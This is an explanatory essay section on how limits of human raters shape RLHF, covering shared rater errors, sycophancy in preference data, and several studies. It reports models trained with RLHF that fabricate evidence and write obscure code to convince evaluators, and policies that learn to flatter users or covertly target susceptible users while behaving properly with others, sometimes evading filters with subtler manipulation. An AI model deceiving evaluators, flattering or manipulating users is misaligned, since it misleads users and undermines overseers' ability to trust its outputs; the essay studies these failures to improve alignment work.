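In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, crowd workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, despite warnings from Bai and colleagues. This is some of the plainest evidence of errors that raters share. The team had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking, but a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to detect, requiring only one click.

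The low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, about 63%, is harder to interpret because random errors alone could produce it. If researchers and workers each identified the better answer 75.5% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree 63% of the time without any shared bias. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, which suggests that some of the disagreement was noise. A model fitted to thousands of judgements averages out individual errors, so it can reflect the crowd's general view better than any single worker does.

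Averaging ratings can't add knowledge that most of the raters lack. Bai and colleagues describe a model's answer to a question about the origin of the word "gaol". The answer was fluent and named Old French and Medieval Latin sources, but it contained subtle mistakes that most readers would struggle to notice without a reference book. They warn that once errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalising them, and training no longer discourages the policy from making them.

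Suppose a wrong answer reads slightly better than a correct one, so raters who miss the error choose it 60% of the time, while raters who notice the error never do. If 10% of raters notice, the wrong answer wins 54% of comparisons on average, and adding more raters doesn't change this if the same share notice. The wrong answer loses most comparisons once more than one rater in six notices the error.

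A wider pool can therefore correct an error if it adds enough people who notice it. If one rater in ten is an expert who always catches the mistake, and the others still catch it 10% of the time as before, 19% of raters notice it and the wrong answer's share falls to 48.6%, just low enough to change the sign of the reward. If only one rater in a hundred is an expert, the wrong answer still gets a majority.

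Anthropic's reward models also favoured confident errors. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the largest was right 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The worst case was an explanation of American presidential elections that said there are 270 electors. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Anthropic's researchers had written this answer, so the training data's poor coverage of human writing may also have contributed.

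### Sycophancy in preference data

The most thoroughly studied shared bias is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five commercial and open chat assistants across four kinds of free-form task. To look for a cause, they analysed helpfulness comparisons released by Anthropic. They used a language model to label features of about 15,000 pairs of answers, such as whether an answer was truthful, authoritative or in line with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive.

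This analysis can't show that raters wanted agreement for its own sake, because agreeable answers may differ in other ways that the labels missed. In a more direct test, the team wrote answers to users who held one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the facts, the sycophantic answer usually scored lower, but it still scored higher about 45% of the time for the most difficult misconceptions. Human raters also preferred the sycophantic answer in a minority of cases, and did so more often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

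Raters and reward models may reject a true answer because it is curt. Collecting comparisons that include better corrections can fix this, but not when raters share the misconception being corrected.

Anthropic's method of collecting preference data may have added to the bias. Its crowd workers judged replies to their own messages, so a worker who stated an opinion was also the person a sycophantic reply would flatter. Having someone else judge the replies might reduce the effect, although a rater who shared the worker's opinion could still favor the sycophantic reply.

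According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Shapira and colleagues later found that whether training amplifies such a bias depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's view and reward across the starting policy's answers. In the simplest case, this means comparing the average reward of answers that endorse the view with the average reward of the rest. Suppose the starting policy endorses a false claim in 20% of its answers, and those answers score 1.2 on average while the rest score 1.0. Training will at first make endorsement more common, even if the highest-scoring answer is a correction.

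A developer can therefore measure the risk before training by sampling answers from the starting policy, scoring them and comparing the two averages. In 2023 the evidence showed mainly that assistants were sycophantic and that preference data rewarded sycophancy. The newer theory predicts which biases a policy will pick up, but it doesn't remove them from the data.

### Policies that learn to mislead

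Raters' limits become more serious when the policy adapts to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, two tasks with known correct answers. People then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct.

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. On the reading task, the trained models made up or selected evidence to support wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, but training rewarded outputs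 that looked right, including some that were wrong.

Repeated collection normally corrects a reward model because raters recognise the faults in the new policy's answers. Wen's subjects recognised fewer faults in the model's answers after RLHF than before, so fresh labels would have been less accurate just where the reward model needed correcting. Further rounds could then reinforce the mistake, and Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies may settle on shared blind spots in this way. But Wen's team didn't run repeated rounds, so this is an inference from their result.

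A wide pool of raters is no protection if a policy can tell which people are easy to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from users simulated by other language models, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The policies reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the policies learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

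Averaging fails here because the policy can vary its reply with the user's message. Suppose a manipulative reply gains 1 point of approval from a susceptible user and loses 1 from anyone else. If every user received it, average approval would fall by 0.96, and training would remove it. If only the susceptible 2% received it, average approval would rise by 0.02, with no loss of approval from other users. Training also compares answers to the same message, so in conversations with susceptible users the manipulative reply earns the full 1 point. Adding more resistant users makes those conversations rarer but does not weaken the incentive within them.

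The same pattern makes the behaviour hard to detect. A test on 100 randomly chosen users would include about two susceptible ones, with a 13% chance of including none. Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety training and using a language model to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the policies learned subtler forms of manipulation.

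The users were simulated, and real people may react differently or change their minds after a bad experience. Approval from real users can accompany a shift towards flattery, as later happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That shift was broad, though, and OpenAI's accounts don't describe the model targeting susceptible people.

### Better judgements instead of more of them

If most raters miss an error, a developer has to raise the share who notice it. In the earlier calculation, this share had to rise from 10% to about 17% before the correct answer started to win most comparisons. If it reached 30%, the wrong answer would win only 42% of comparisons. Sending medical questions to doctors and programs to programmers could help far more than adding thousands of raters at random, because the experts would no longer be outnumbered.

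Expert labels are better than lay ones, but they can also be wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that language models trained to criticise code caught more errors than the contractors OpenAI paid to review it. Experts who trained in the same way may also miss the same errors.

More time should help most with errors that anyone could find by looking. Raters need no special skill to click a link or search a long passage for a quotation that isn't there. But Wen's subjects already had several minutes per output and still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The study shows that raters can be deceived under such a time limit, but not how much an extra ten minutes would have helped. If careful checking takes five times as long, the same budget buys a fifth as many judgements. By the square-root-log law fitted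 to simulated data, a large project would lose little from that reduction, so it may often be better to spend the money on accuracy than on more judgements.

AI assistance can help people notice more errors without requiring every rater to be an expert. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false claims than it did alone and caught about as many errors. These findings suggest that AI assistance improves the checking of code, where a reviewer can often confirm a reported bug. They apply less easily to questions of taste or values, and Williams's results show that a policy may learn to get past an AI judge too.

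Targeted comparisons address a different weakness, a lack of pairs that reveal the relevant difference. Zhang's team made hidden preferences learnable by changing which answers the judge compared. To stop its characters from replying in English to messages in Hindi, Meta combined extra comparisons with examples of the failure. In both cases the judge could tell which answer was better once the right pair appeared. More pairs containing a subtle factual error would help only if someone first pointed out the error or checked the claim against a source.

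Bai and colleagues similarly consider human feedback most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down as rules, and they doubt that it is the best way to train a model to be honest. Developers can settle many factual questions with other sources, so they don't have to rely on raters to answer those questions correctly.
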